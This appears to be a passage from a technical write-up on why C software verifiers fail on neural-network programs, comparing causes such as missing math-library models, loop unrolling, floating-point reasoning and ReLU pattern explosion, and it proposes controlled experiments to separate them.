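The study isolates only one possible cause, the lack of models for the mathematical functions in the C library. If a verifier has no definition of tanh, for example, it may reject the program or assume that tanh can return almost any value. Manino and colleagues identified 180 programs that call such functions and supplied C code for the functions. With one of the two libraries they tried, CBMC's incorrect verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5.

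Missing functions can't explain the failures on ReLU networks. The single-component programs account for about 140 of the 180, and programs with recurrent tanh networks for the other 40. This also fits CBMC's 25 remaining errors, since 24 of its original errors were on SAT ReLU networks.

Other unsupported features of C affected some tools. CPAchecker stopped with an error at `memset`, a standard function that the network code uses to clear a matrix. 2LS returned "unknown" for 894 programs, far more than the 180 that call the mathematical functions. In almost a third of all cases without a verdict, the tool stopped within seconds, which suggests that the tools often rejected a program without seriously analyzing it.

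Indirect evidence suggests that unrolled matrix loops are a problem. ESBMC first executes the program symbolically, unrolling its loops, and then passes the resulting formula to a solver. On SAT ReLU networks, its memory use rose with network size, then dropped to almost nothing above about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues suggest that ESBMC ran out of time at different stages, since symbolic execution typically needs less memory than solving. If so, the largest networks never reached the solver, so their activation patterns could not have slowed it. Manino and colleagues also cite earlier work in which software verifiers couldn't prove that two matrix multiplication methods were equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10, even though matrix multiplication contains no ReLU.

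The polynomial networks are further evidence that pattern explosion is not the only cause. ESBMC solved only 6 of these 96 programs, and the number of feasible patterns is too small to explain this. A hidden layer of 1,024 neurons with one input has at most 1,025 activation regions, and the queries cover an interval only 0.1 wide. Deeper networks can have more regions, but typically have about one per neuron. A solver could still waste time on impossible combinations of phases.

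Pattern explosion could still matter a great deal for the SAT ReLU networks, which encode arbitrary logical formulas. In the enumeration experiment described earlier, Z3 took 5.9 days on a network with 38 ReLUs, so even a small number of neurons can be enough to slow a solver down. But the study did not run the same network without its ReLUs, in another kind of arithmetic, or with a different way of representing arrays in memory, so we can't separate the effect of pattern explosion from the effects of floating-point reasoning or the tools' memory models.

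### A proposed test for pattern explosion

An experiment could separate these causes by starting with one small network in C and changing one property at a time. Two hidden layers of four neurons would be a sensible starting size, since that is the widest Lipschitz-bounded network that ESBMC proved safe. The layers can then grow until the tool begins to fail.

A test can vary the number of unstable neurons while keeping layer sizes and loops the same. Adding a constant M to a neuron's bias makes the neuron stable if M is large enough to keep it active for every allowed input. Subtracting M times the connecting weight from the bias of each neuron in the next layer then cancels the addition. In the running example with a and b between 0 and 4, the pre-activation v ranges from −8 to 4. Adding 9 makes it always positive, and changing the bias of p from −2 to −11 cancels the 9. The neuron p then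 effectively receives v instead of ReLU(v), but the code still contains the if-statement. *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025) does the opposite, making stable neurons unstable so that queries are harder.

**Replacing ReLU with the identity** removes the if-statements and leaves every pre-activation unchanged. The program keeps its matrix loops, arrays and floating-point arithmetic but has only one path. In real arithmetic, it computes the same function as the version in which every ReLU is stable and active, so comparing the two shows how much time the if-statements add when there is only one activation pattern.

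Experiments should vary the number of feasible patterns separately from the number of unstable neurons. A layer of 12 unstable neurons has at most 13 patterns if one input varies, but can have 4,096 if 12 inputs vary. Fixing inputs also simplifies the arithmetic, so each query needs to be compared with its own version in which the identity function replaces each ReLU.

A comparison of dense and sparse weights should include two sparse versions of the network, one with random weights set to zero and one divided into separate blocks. Both should keep the zeros in the weight arrays so that the loops run as often as in the dense version. The number of unstable neurons should also stay the same, which may require adjusting the biases.

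A network with small whole-number weights and inputs can be switched between integer and floating-point arithmetic without rounding in either version, as long as the integer type is wide enough to avoid overflow.

Measurements for each run should include the number of forks, the number of solver queries, the time per query and the number of feasible leaves in the execution tree. An independent count of activation patterns can be used to check the number of leaves. For tools such as CBMC and ESBMC, which combine many paths into one formula, the number of forks is of little use, and it is better to record the time before the first solver call, the size of the formula and the solver's count of decisions. The compiled code should also be checked, since the compiler may have removed the branches.

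The possible outcomes would point to different causes:

| Outcome | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The identity version also times out | Matrix loops, memory model or arithmetic |
| The identity version is fast on integers but slow on floating-point numbers | Floating-point reasoning |
| The identity version is fast, but the version with only stable ReLUs is slow | Ruling out impossible phases, which cheap bounds might fix |
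| Total time grows with the number of feasible leaves, while time per query stays about the same | Pattern explosion in the symbolic execution engine |
| Time per query grows with the number of unstable neurons, although feasible leaves remain few | The solver's search through impossible combinations |
| Separate blocks are much faster than dense weights, with similar numbers of leaves | Dependence between neurons |

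Each setting needs several networks, because the number of regions varies even between networks of the same size. Safe and unsafe programs need separate averages, since a tool can find a violation early by luck. For safe programs, the limit on the output should stay at the same relative distance above the true maximum, so that the property doesn't become easier to prove.

Running every version with and without a technique tests whether it reduces path explosion. If the technique speeds up the identity version as much as the ReLU version, it is probably reducing the time spent on arithmetic or loops. A technique that reduces pattern explosion should help more as the number of feasible patterns grows and make little difference when every neuron is stable.
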